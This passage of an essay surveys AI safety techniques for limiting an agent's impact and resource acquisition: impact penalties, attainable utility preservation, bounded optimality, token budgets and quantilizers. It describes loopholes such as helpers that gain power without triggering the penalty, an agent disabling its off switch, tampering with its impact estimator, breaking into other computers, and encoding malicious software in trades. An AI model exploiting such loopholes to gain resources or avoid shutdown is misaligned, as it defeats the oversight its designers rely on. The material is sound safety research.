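where u is the score for the task, I is the size of the AI's impact and μ (mu) is the price. They put an upper limit on u, so that no reward can justify an enormous impact, and they want a score near that limit to be fairly easy to reach.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact, I, by comparing the world as the AI expects it to become with a world in which nobody ever switched it on. The second world has to be possible, so they imagine sending the switch-on signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then suggest choosing millions or even billions of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly take over much of the world without changing some of them. The impact is the largest difference between the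 two worlds in the probability of any combination of values for these facts.

The measure penalises resource use only when its effects are large enough to notice, whereas a meter would count all of it. The facts it tracks can include electricity consumption for the whole county, provided that the AI's normal use is too small to notice in that total. They can't include the AI's own consumption, which immediately reveals whether the AI is on. A robot would incur no penalty for running a few extra calculations, but a large one for taking over a data centre.

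Chance events complicate the comparison, because almost any action can have large effects. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI serves apricots for breakfast to an unpredictable voter, and the apricots partly influence the vote that decides a close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, so they consider only what the AI could have predicted.

Useful actions are a harder problem because people who notice that an AI has done anything may talk about it and change their plans, which could affect economic policy or the later development of AI. The penalty weight μ may then have no safe setting. Suppose that pouring the water and looking has an impact of 10, and that taking over the data centre has an impact of 10,000. If μ is between about 0.000003 and 0.095, the robot pours and looks. Now suppose that a flaw in the measure gives the takeover an impact of only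 10.2. If a designer starts with a high μ and lowers it, the robot will do nothing until μ reaches about 0.096, and then take over the data centre. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions could change nothing and the next could lead straight to dangerous behaviour.

Armstrong and Levinstein also look for ways to let a low-impact AI do something important. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, for example, one AI could calculate the horizontal coordinate for aiming it and another the vertical. Each would care only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so each AI counts its own answer as having little impact, although the two answers together save the Earth. The example also shows how a penalty on each system can fail to limit what many systems do together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest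 making the AIs indifferent to one another, but say this only patches one problem and doesn't prove there are no others. They also worry that an AI could alter the part of itself that estimates its impact, much as a robot might tamper with its meter.

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by what the agent makes impossible. Their *relative reachability* penalty is the average, over all possible states of the world, of

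max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

A state is more reachable when the agent can get to it sooner or more reliably. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. A simpler penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline would be the same for both.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes unrelated to its task. In one of the team's small test worlds, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Comparing each action with doing nothing *at that moment* avoids both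 problems, if the comparison extends far enough ahead to include delayed effects.

Relative reachability is a poor safeguard against resource acquisition because it penalises an agent only for losing the ability to reach states. An agent that takes over a data centre can usually reach more states than before, so it may receive no penalty for the takeover.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) is the penalty that deals most directly with resource acquisition. The researcher Alexander Turner explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that it starts from a partial goal, such as making widgets, that doesn't mention breaking things or interfering with others. It then subtracts a penalty based on how much the agent changes its ability to achieve other goals.

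The designer chooses a set of these other goals, called auxiliary goals. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could get on goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the agent's score for an action as

task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

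Here "nothing" is the option of doing nothing for one step, and the sums run over all the auxiliary goals.

More computers help with almost any goal, so taking over a data centre raises nearly every Qᵢ. Suppose the robot could score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing now, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 if it had the data centre. The differences add up to 1.4, and the divisor is 1, so at λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.7 and the robot's score falls from 0.98 to 0.28. If pouring the water and looking change each figure by only 0.01, the penalty is 0.015 and the score is 0.935.

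Turner and colleagues use the example of shutdown to explain why they penalise an agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. An agent that hides from the people who have come to switch it off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Penalising changes in either direction does discourage it, because the agent is then penalised for staying active as it would be for any other large gain in ability.

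Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five tiny grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid. The agent could push a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bump into a person, disable its own off switch, save a vase but put it back on the conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to a person. An agent with no penalty did the first three. The full AUP agent, which could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world, avoided all five. Relative reachability failed on the off switch and the vase, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used their baseline and also penalised gains.

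The auxiliary goals in these tests were random and unrelated to crates or people. The main experiments used thirty, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. The method depends on this correlation to protect things that nobody thought to list.

A simpler version of the agent, which compared its options only one step ahead, disabled the off switch. If it had done nothing for one step, it could still have disabled the switch afterwards, so acting at once made little difference to its abilities. An agent that acquired a data centre in many small steps could get past a short comparison in much the same way.

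Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules and the world has billions of possible states. The agent earned rewards for tasks such as creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. In the hardest of four tasks, AUP with a single auxiliary goal, which a program derived from random exploration, earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. In the other three, side effects fell to between 28% and about 75% of the ordinary agent's, and in one of those AUP also earned less reward. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

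*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent works. It uses conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that set a threshold from past errors, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits mistakes that people can repair, but it offers less protection against a takeover, because even one failure may be too many.

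The experiments are also mostly about damage. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis on AUP, examines whether designers can build agents that don't seek power without first solving the full alignment problem. Its evidence comes from the same kinds of small grids and cell games. None of the tests described above offered the agent extra computers, and the closest any came to a gain in power was disabling the off switch.

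### A helper that triggers no penalty

The main theoretical objection to AUP is that a helper can gain power on the agent's behalf. Armstrong's *Appendix*, another of his 2020 posts, illustrates this with a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Any robot that enters a square in one of the alcoves along the way gains the power to teleport anywhere. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that can be reached only by teleporting, so the penalty depends on how quickly the robot could get to an alcove.

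Alone, the robot behaves well. It zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove, and never gains the power to teleport. But if there are materials nearby, it can build a helper. While it builds, it stays two moves from an alcove, so its measured ability doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty because doing nothing is the baseline. The helper walks into the alcove and teleports to the blue button.

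The penalty fails here because it measures only what the robot itself could do. The longer post shows the same gap in several versions of the method. It also shows that a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. A helper therefore undermines relative reachability less, since that method penalises only losses, but relative reachability did little to prevent resource acquisition in the first place.

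An agent may not need a helper to avoid the penalty. AUP measures the agent's ability as if it could switch to an auxiliary goal at any time, so the agent can lower its measured ability by restricting what it will be able to do later. In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot is supposed to keep away from a button. If it makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can pass close by without a penalty, because it can no longer reach the button. A cauldron robot might similarly take over a data centre and lock the computers so that they could work only on cauldrons. It would have 10,000 computer-hours for its task and hardly any more ability to pursue the auxiliary goals.

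A comment on *Appendix* accepts the argument and calls the problem "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement", but suggests that the fault lies in a particular design choice, because it seems that researchers should be able to define an agent's own power precisely.

One redesign would use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. The locked data centre would then count in full because it increases the robot's ability to fill cauldrons. But the penalty would no longer protect vases or people unrelated to the task. The robot could also still exploit the comparison with doing nothing by programming the helper to wait one step if it is finished on time and to start immediately if it is finished one step late. At each stage, continuing to build and pausing would then lead to about the same result, so the penalty would be close to zero. Once the helper was running, the robot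 could do nothing and incur no penalty.

Another comment, on the longer post, considers removing the comparison with doing nothing. The agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. According to the comment, the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish helpers from humans.

It is also unclear how often an agent could use this loophole. A helper has to leave the agent's measured ability almost unchanged for every auxiliary goal at once, and Armstrong accepts that a large set of goals makes this much harder. But he argues that a powerful agent has more ways to meet those conditions than he had in his toy corridor example, and that the penalty doesn't need to be zero, only lower than it would be without the helper. Arbital proposes combining low impact with mild optimisation, because an agent that isn't searching for the best possible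 plan is less likely to find a subtle flaw in the measure. This helps only if mild optimisation also rules out building a second AI that optimises harder.

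## Bounded optimality and the cost of thinking

The earlier arguments assume maximisers that find their best plan without using any time or resources. A real system has to compute how good its plans are, and while it does, deadlines pass and patients get worse. Thinking uses time and resources whether or not a designer adds a penalty for computation to restrain the system. A theory older than AI safety deals with how an agent should act under these limits.

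Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, began this work in the 1950s. He pointed out that people and firms have limited time and ability to deliberate, and he called the study of their choices *bounded rationality*. He described them as satisficers, who stop searching at the first option that is good enough. According to *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), this account describes many real decision-makers well but gives no general method for designing one.

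Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, came closer to a method. In his example, a computer in an intensive-care unit estimates the probability that a patient with breathing trouble has a condition that is costly to treat. A longer calculation gives a more precise estimate, but the patient is gasping for breath while it runs. Horvitz multiplies the value of the more precise estimate by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. The product rises and then falls, and the computer should stop at the peak.

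The best method also depends on urgency. Random simulation is slow but eventually precise, while a simplified model of the illness quickly gives a rough answer. If the patient deteriorates faster, the simplified model becomes the better choice. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule that needs almost no calculation may be better than either.

### The value of one more computation

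Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made the trade-off precise around 1990 by giving each possible computation a value:

value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of computing

*Learning to select computations* (2017) defines both terms to include any later computations the agent would make. The agent keeps computing while some computation has a positive value, then stops and takes the action that looks best.

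A model from Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, can be applied to a robot that has two ways to fill a cauldron. Carrying buckets works half the time. The robot knows nothing about the other option, a new pump, so it treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It can simulate the pump before it chooses, and each simulation succeeds as often as the real pump would. After s successes and f failures, the robot's estimate of the pump's success rate is

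(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

With no simulations, both options have an expected score of 0.5. One success raises the estimate for the pump to 2/3, and the robot uses the pump. One failure lowers it to 1/3, and the robot carries buckets. The two results are equally likely, so the expected score after one simulation is ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2, or about 0.583. If a simulation takes a minute and each minute of delay lowers the score by 0.02, the net gain is about 0.083 − 0.02 = 0.063, and the robot should run the simulation.

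Suppose the first simulation succeeds. A second success would raise the estimate to 3/4, and a failure would bring it back to 1/2, the same as for the buckets. Neither result would give the robot a reason to switch to buckets, so a second simulation alone has no benefit. Two failures in a row would make it switch, for a gain of 0.1, but the probability of that is only 1/6. The expected gain is therefore about 0.017, less than the cost of a single simulation, so the robot stops simulating and uses the pump.

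If each minute lowers the score by only 0.01, a robot that looks one simulation ahead still stops after the first simulation. The best policy is to stop when the numbers of successes and failures differ by two, or after five simulations, whichever comes first. This policy has an expected score of 0.577, compared with 0.573 for the short-sighted robot. Hay and colleagues prove that an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop computing too early but never continues when it should stop.

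Even if the robot learned the pump's exact success rate, its expected score would rise only to 0.625. Thinking can therefore add at most 0.125, and since each one-minute simulation subtracts 0.01, the robot should run at most 12.5 simulations on average. Hay and colleagues prove more generally that the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation.

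A particular run can use more simulations than the average. If the robot knew that the pump's success rate was either 1/3 or 2/3, and the penalty per simulation were small enough, the best policy would be to keep simulating for as long as successes and failures stayed nearly equal. Long runs would be very unlikely, but there would be no fixed maximum. When every rate is possible, there is a maximum, but it grows as the penalty shrinks. Hay and colleagues prove a bound of 22 simulations for a penalty of 0.01 each and 247 for a penalty of 0.001.

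### Answers that improve with time

Stopping early is useful only if the program has an answer ready. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy used the term *anytime algorithm* in 1988 for a program that can be interrupted at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. A chess program can work this way by searching one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeping the best move found so far. An anytime algorithm's *performance profile* is a curve that shows how good its answer is at each moment.

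Anytime algorithms make external caps on computation less disruptive. An operator who stops such an algorithm after 20 hours still gets a usable answer and loses only the improvement that more hours would have brought.

Deciding when to stop also takes computation. Before calculating the value of its next computation, an agent should in principle decide whether that calculation is worthwhile, then whether making that decision is worthwhile, and so on. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) calls the optimal solution intractable because of this regress, but argues that some reasoning about reasoning can still be better than none. Looking only one step ahead is a common compromise. Horvitz expected that designers would have to limit such reasoning by experiment or rule of thumb.

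### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by having the designer choose the whole program in advance, so the agent doesn't have to find the best computation each time it acts. They compare this with two older standards. A *perfectly rational* agent maximises expected utility and calculates instantly. A *calculatively rational* agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started calculating. In chess, it may find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

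Their own standard is *bounded optimality*. Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs that it can run, and E the range of environments the agent may face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when program l runs on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = the l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E)

A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2^67,000,000 different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules, including the time limit. That program is bounded-optimal even if it often plays moves a perfect player would avoid. Since the comparison includes only programs the machine can run, some program always meets the standard, although finding it may be very hard.

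Russell and Subramanian find the best program for a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives, which happens at a time it can't predict. It has 40 neural networks, which take from 1 to 40 seconds to run, and the slower ones are more accurate. A single fast network makes many mistakes, but a single slow one is often still running when the next letter arrives, in which case the current letter goes to the reject bin.

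The best program runs several networks in order of increasing accuracy and uses the answer from the most accurate one that has finished. The sorter does best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence performs about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grows as arrival times become more irregular.

Proving that a program is exactly the best for a machine is rarely possible, so Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l meets it if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every level of complexity n above n₀,

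V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

Here V* is a program's lowest score in any environment of complexity n, and kM is the machine M with k times the speed or memory. In their words, such a program is "basically along the right lines if it just needs a faster (larger) machine".

They use this standard to build a program that works well whatever the deadline. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, until it is interrupted. Suppose the last program it completed was designed for b seconds. Completing the next one would have brought the total running time to less than 4b seconds, so the interruption came before 4b seconds. A machine four times as fast does that much work in b seconds, so on that machine the combined program is always at least as good as one designed for the actual deadline. In the mail-sorting simulation, the combined program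 on the faster machine had higher throughput and accuracy than the purpose-built sequences at every arrival rate tested.

### A price for departing from habit

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, measure thinking by how far it moves an agent from its default behaviour. Before it thinks, the agent would choose each option x with probability p₀(x). After thinking, it chooses with probabilities p(x) that maximise

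Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second, known as relative entropy, is zero if the agent keeps to its default and grows as the agent departs from it. The parameter β (beta) represents the agent's resources. The solution is

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(βU(x))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. As β approaches 0, the agent simply follows its default. As β approaches infinity, it always chooses the option with the highest utility, like a perfect maximiser.

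The cauldron robot's three original plans had success probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98. Suppose that by default it pours and looks 90% of the time, analyses footage 9.99% of the time, and takes over a data centre 0.01% of the time.

| β | Pour and look | Pour and analyse footage | Take over a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.013% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 45.0% | 0.12% |
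| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 4.3% | 95.7% |
| towards infinity | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Ortega and Braun show that β behaves like the number of options an agent samples before taking the best one. They illustrate this with an urn of balls numbered 1 to 10, in which the highest numbers are rare. If the player keeps the highest number drawn and each draw costs 0.02, it is best to stop after 35 draws. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) gives an exact procedure, in which the agent draws options from its default distribution and accepts each with a probability that rises with its utility.

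In this model, a limit on thinking makes a takeover less likely, but only because the default plan is usually harmless. The formula penalizes changes to the probabilities, but does not count the computers that the chosen plan uses. If the default plan took over the data centre half the time, a robot that did no thinking would do the same. Ortega and Braun also leave open how their information cost relates to the running time and memory of real programs.

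They add a condition that matters more for safety: the agent "must not be able to reason about his constraints". This avoids a paradox, because an agent that had to find the best choice subject to its own limits would face a harder problem than an unlimited agent does. Instead, the agent searches at random until its resources run out. It therefore can't plan to escape its limit, but a system that knows how much computing it has left doesn't meet the condition.

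### Language models trained to a token budget

AI developers now train language models to limit their own reasoning, mainly because long answers are slow and expensive. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction to each mathematics problem, such as to think for 2,000 tokens, and trained a small model with the reward

(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

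Missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. In a second version, the requested length is a maximum, and a correct answer receives a higher reward if it is shorter.

The first version scored about 1% lower than the same model trained without length instructions. The second matched that model, often with as little as half the tokens of the first. On mathematics, the subject on which the model had practised, average lengths were within about 3% of the request, but on other subjects they were off by 20% to 40%. Larger projects have also adopted the method. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reports that the Korean company Naver used both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

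A model can also learn a limit without being asked to. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on hard mathematics problems with a fixed cap on answer length. Answers that reached the cap unfinished received no reward. They then tested the models with larger budgets on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The results below are for Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens.

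| Tokens allowed in the test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training greatly improved the model's accuracy within the cap, but the model gained nothing from tokens beyond 16,000. With 64,000 tokens available, its answers averaged 6,220 tokens across three such runs, compared with 27,320 for the original model. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main mathematics runs, which covered three models. Making a trained model continue did not help much either. When Zavidnyi and colleagues removed the final answer of a model trained with a 4,000-token cap and told it to keep thinking, its AIME accuracy with 64,000 tokens stayed the same.

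The loss depends on the task. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model trained with the 8,000-token cap scored 2.2 points below the original with 64,000 tokens allowed, and the average answer fell from 11,150 tokens to 4,560. On a programming benchmark it lost one point, and answers shrank from 38,320 tokens to 8,310. Much of the original model's longer reasoning on these tasks was apparently unnecessary.

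In other experiments too, tight budgets did the most harm on problems that need long reasoning. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a budget of 2,048 tokens raised a small model's accuracy by 2.5 points on problems it had previously solved or attempted in under 512 tokens, but lowered it by 5.9 points on those that had taken more than 2,048. On mathematics benchmarks in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026), raising the budget from 5,120 to 6,144 tokens improved accuracy by about a point or less. But tests on familiar problems can understate the benefit of a larger budget. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found no clear benefit from training budgets above 256 tokens on the kind of problem used in training, while accuracy on unfamiliar problems kept rising as the budget grew to 4,096.

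### When the best program gets a bigger machine

A model that has learned a budget has less use for a larger one, at least for its own reasoning, which modestly supports using this training as a safeguard. But these experiments tested how well models answer questions and gave them no opportunity to acquire computers. Like an external budget, a learned token budget also doesn't cover the work of programs that the model starts.

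The theory of bounded optimality doesn't rule out acquisition either. In the earlier example, the robot choosing between buckets and the pump loses 0.01 for each minute of delay, and its best policy has an expected score of 0.577. Suppose the robot can also break into a neighbour's computer, which takes two minutes and lets it run simulations a thousand times as fast. A hundred simulations on that computer would bring the expected score to 0.624, before subtracting 0.001 for the time they take and 0.02 for the break-in. The result is 0.603, which is higher than 0.577, so the best program breaks in.

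This is consistent with Russell and Subramanian's definition. M is still the machine that runs the robot's program, the neighbour's computer is part of the environment E, and breaking in is one of the actions available to the program. The definition fixes the machine on which the program starts, but the program can still use other machines. Limiting how much a system can think therefore doesn't limit the resources it can acquire and, like tightening an external cap, may even encourage it to acquire more.

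Delay does discourage some acquisitions. If the break-in took five minutes, the robot could score at most 0.625 − 0.05 = 0.575 and would do better with its own computer. But a program's bounded optimality depends on everything it does while it runs. If the robot faced a similar choice with a new pump every day, the faster computer would raise its score by about 0.046 each time, and after about thirteen choices the gains would make up for even an hour spent breaking in.

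Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as the designer's measure of success, so the program doesn't have to represent it or reason about any of this. A training process that rewarded only results could therefore produce a program that takes over computers without reasoning about why doing so helps. The asymptotic standard creates an incentive to do this, since a program that needs a machine k times as fast to match its best rival can improve by getting one.

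Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies Simon's ideas to current AI agents and argues that an agent's computation includes managing its own limits. He wants an agent that has nearly exhausted its budget to simplify its approach, accept lower quality or "negotiate for additional resources" instead of failing abruptly. Asking an operator for more time is usually harmless, and often what the operator would want. But an agent that can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of asking for a larger budget can also weigh those of using computers without permission.

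A designer could make the utility function count a break-in as a serious harm. The protection would then come from the goal rather than the limit on computation, and the designer would face the problems of measuring resources and delegation. Very tight hardware limits could also help if no program that fits on the machine can carry out a break-in. Otherwise, the designer has to examine what the program can do as well as how long it can think. The best program for a machine is certain to use only that machine if none of its actions, including what it says to people, can give it access to another.

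## Decision rules that stop at good enough

The robot in the pump example broke into its neighbour's computer because it always takes the plan with the higher score. A robot that accepted any plan with an expected score of at least 0.55 could have run one simulation, chosen between the pump and the buckets, and started work.

### Tasks and thresholds

Yudkowsky uses *task* in a narrow sense, which Arbital defines as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. For a maximiser, filling the cauldron by 1 p.m. is not a task, because more effort can always make success slightly more likely.

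Whether the goal becomes a task depends on whether the designer defines "enough" for outcomes, with a *utility function that tops out* at a full cauldron, or for plans, with a satisficer's *acceptance threshold*. With a threshold, the robot can carry out the first plan it finds with an expected score of at least 0.95. Arbital's tentative view is that this rule does describe a task, because a plan either passes or fails, so there is no endless series of plans that satisfy the rule better. Cromwell's rule causes no trouble either, because the threshold doesn't require certainty.

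Harmless plans must be able to reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 95% chance of success, and there is a 10% chance that Mickey will change his mind and tip the cauldron over. No plan that leaves him free to do so can pass, so the only plans that pass are those that restrain him. A designer can avoid this by lowering the threshold or by making the job easier, for example by leaving buckets and a tap next to the cauldron. Increasing the number of ordinary plans that pass makes the robot more likely to find one of them first.

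### Acceptable plans that nobody wanted

Even a reachable threshold permits extreme plans. Flooding the whole workshop fills the cauldron with more than 95% probability, and so does a plan that also wrecks the world after 1 p.m. Similarly, if a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which meets the threshold.

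Limiting the system's planning helps if it considers simple plans first, because it then reaches fewer elaborate ones. Game designers similarly restrict how many moves ahead a computer opponent can search, so that people have a chance of winning. Many AI systems are mild optimisers only because they lack the resources and ability to optimise harder, and this mildness disappears as they improve. A designer could try to keep a capable system mild by giving it just enough computing power for adequate results, but this works only if the system doesn't acquire more.

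The threshold also permits building a maximiser. Suppose the robot could build a helper to fill the cauldron. A helper that uses the same threshold rule would succeed with probability 0.96, and one that maximises would succeed with probability 0.98. Both plans meet the threshold, so the robot could choose either. It could also rewrite its own program to maximise.

Arbital describes satisficing as *reflectively consistent* but not *reflectively stable*. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of choosing, and reflectively stable if it also rejects other ways. A satisficer approves of both satisficing and maximising. A maximiser is usually more stable, because a helper that tries less hard would usually score lower.

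A satisficer can start maximising without building a new machine. At many points in a program, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid the highest-ranked option. Telling the agent to use little effort doesn't help either, because its easiest plan may be to get a maximiser to do the work. Arbital suggests counting a helper's optimisation as the agent's own, so that the agent may build only helpers as mild as itself. That would require a measure of how hard a system is optimising, and researchers don't have a good one.

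### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer* to avoid both faults. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design. A quantilizer needs a *trusted distribution*, which gives each plan a probability, such as the probability that a person would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top plans whose probabilities add up to a fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser restricted to plans that the distribution contains.

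Suppose the trusted distribution for the cauldron robot's three plans is the default from the earlier example, shown again in the first row of the table.

| q | Pour and look | Pour and analyse footage | Take over a data centre | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.9520 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.98% | 0.02% | 0.9540 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.9700 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0.9701 |
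| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.9800 |

Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 gives most of the possible improvement. Reducing it further to 0.01 adds only 0.00009 to the score and makes a takeover ten times as likely.

The guarantee follows from the way the quantilizer divides up the probability. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans it keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. If a plan straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts. For every plan, therefore,

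Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that plan a would do, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the system followed the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why. For example, if a disastrous plan has a probability of one in a million under that distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it with probability at most one in ten thousand.

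No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer. If a rule gave some plan a probability above p(a)/q, it would break the guarantee if all the harm lay in that plan. A designer who doesn't know where the harm lies must therefore keep every plan's probability at or below p(a)/q. Within that limit, the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring plans get as much probability as allowed, which is how the quantilizer assigns it.

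*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The pick is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected the apples, whereas someone who selects as hard as possible for a flawed sign of quality may end up with the rotten one.

The same ceiling makes a quantilizer less likely to build a maximiser. If delegating to a maximiser is rare in the trusted distribution, the quantilizer does it at most 1/q times as often, however well the maximiser would do the job. By contrast, if a system is instead penalised for departing from a default, a high enough score can make even a very rare plan likely. The quantilizer's protection depends on delegation being rare, which may no longer be true of a distribution copied from human behaviour, because many people now hand tedious jobs to AI agents.

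### Repeated choices and untrustworthy distributions

The guarantee covers only a single choice. A robot that quantilizes in each of 10,000 separate jobs, with a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster each time, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster. If it followed the trusted distribution instead, that chance would be about 1%.

Quantilizing each step separately is less effective at limiting harm that depends on a combination of choices. If an agent quantilizes each of 20 steps with q = 0.1, any one step becomes at most ten times as likely as under the trusted distribution, but a particular sequence of steps can become 10²⁰ times as likely. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its trusted distribution. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program.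 Coin tosses would almost never produce working malicious software, but the trading program could choose its trades to produce it without ever making a trade more than twice as likely as a coin toss would.

One remedy is to quantilize the whole plan at once. This restores the factor of 1/q but requires the agent to evaluate everything in advance. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead extends the method to many-step decisions by assuming that the harms of separate steps are independent. The calculation is then not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation, but the assumption excludes cases like the trading program.

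The guarantee also allows a quantilizer to multiply any harm already in the trusted distribution. If one person in a thousand would take over the data centre, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do so 10% of the time. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. People's everyday choices may cause a lot of harm along with equally large benefits that offset it, and a quantilizer may keep the harm but lose the benefits.

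A quantilizer's limit on how much it can raise the probability of disaster, a factor of 1/q, also applies to success. If a mathematician's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a proof, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates mathematicians has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. To solve hard problems, the designer has to lower q, which weakens the guarantee against disaster, or find a trusted distribution in which solutions are already likely.

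Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that quantilization has the best guarantee if the score can overrate a plan by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If the score can underrate a plan by any amount but overrate it only slightly, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee. If both errors can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee.

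Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. A car had to reach a finishing line but scored points for being far to the right, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and a pinball player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring fraction q of recorded human attempts. In all three tasks, the optimiser exploited the flaw and did worse than the quantilizers. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's explanation is that the programs only approximate a quantilizer and learn from a limited sample of human play.

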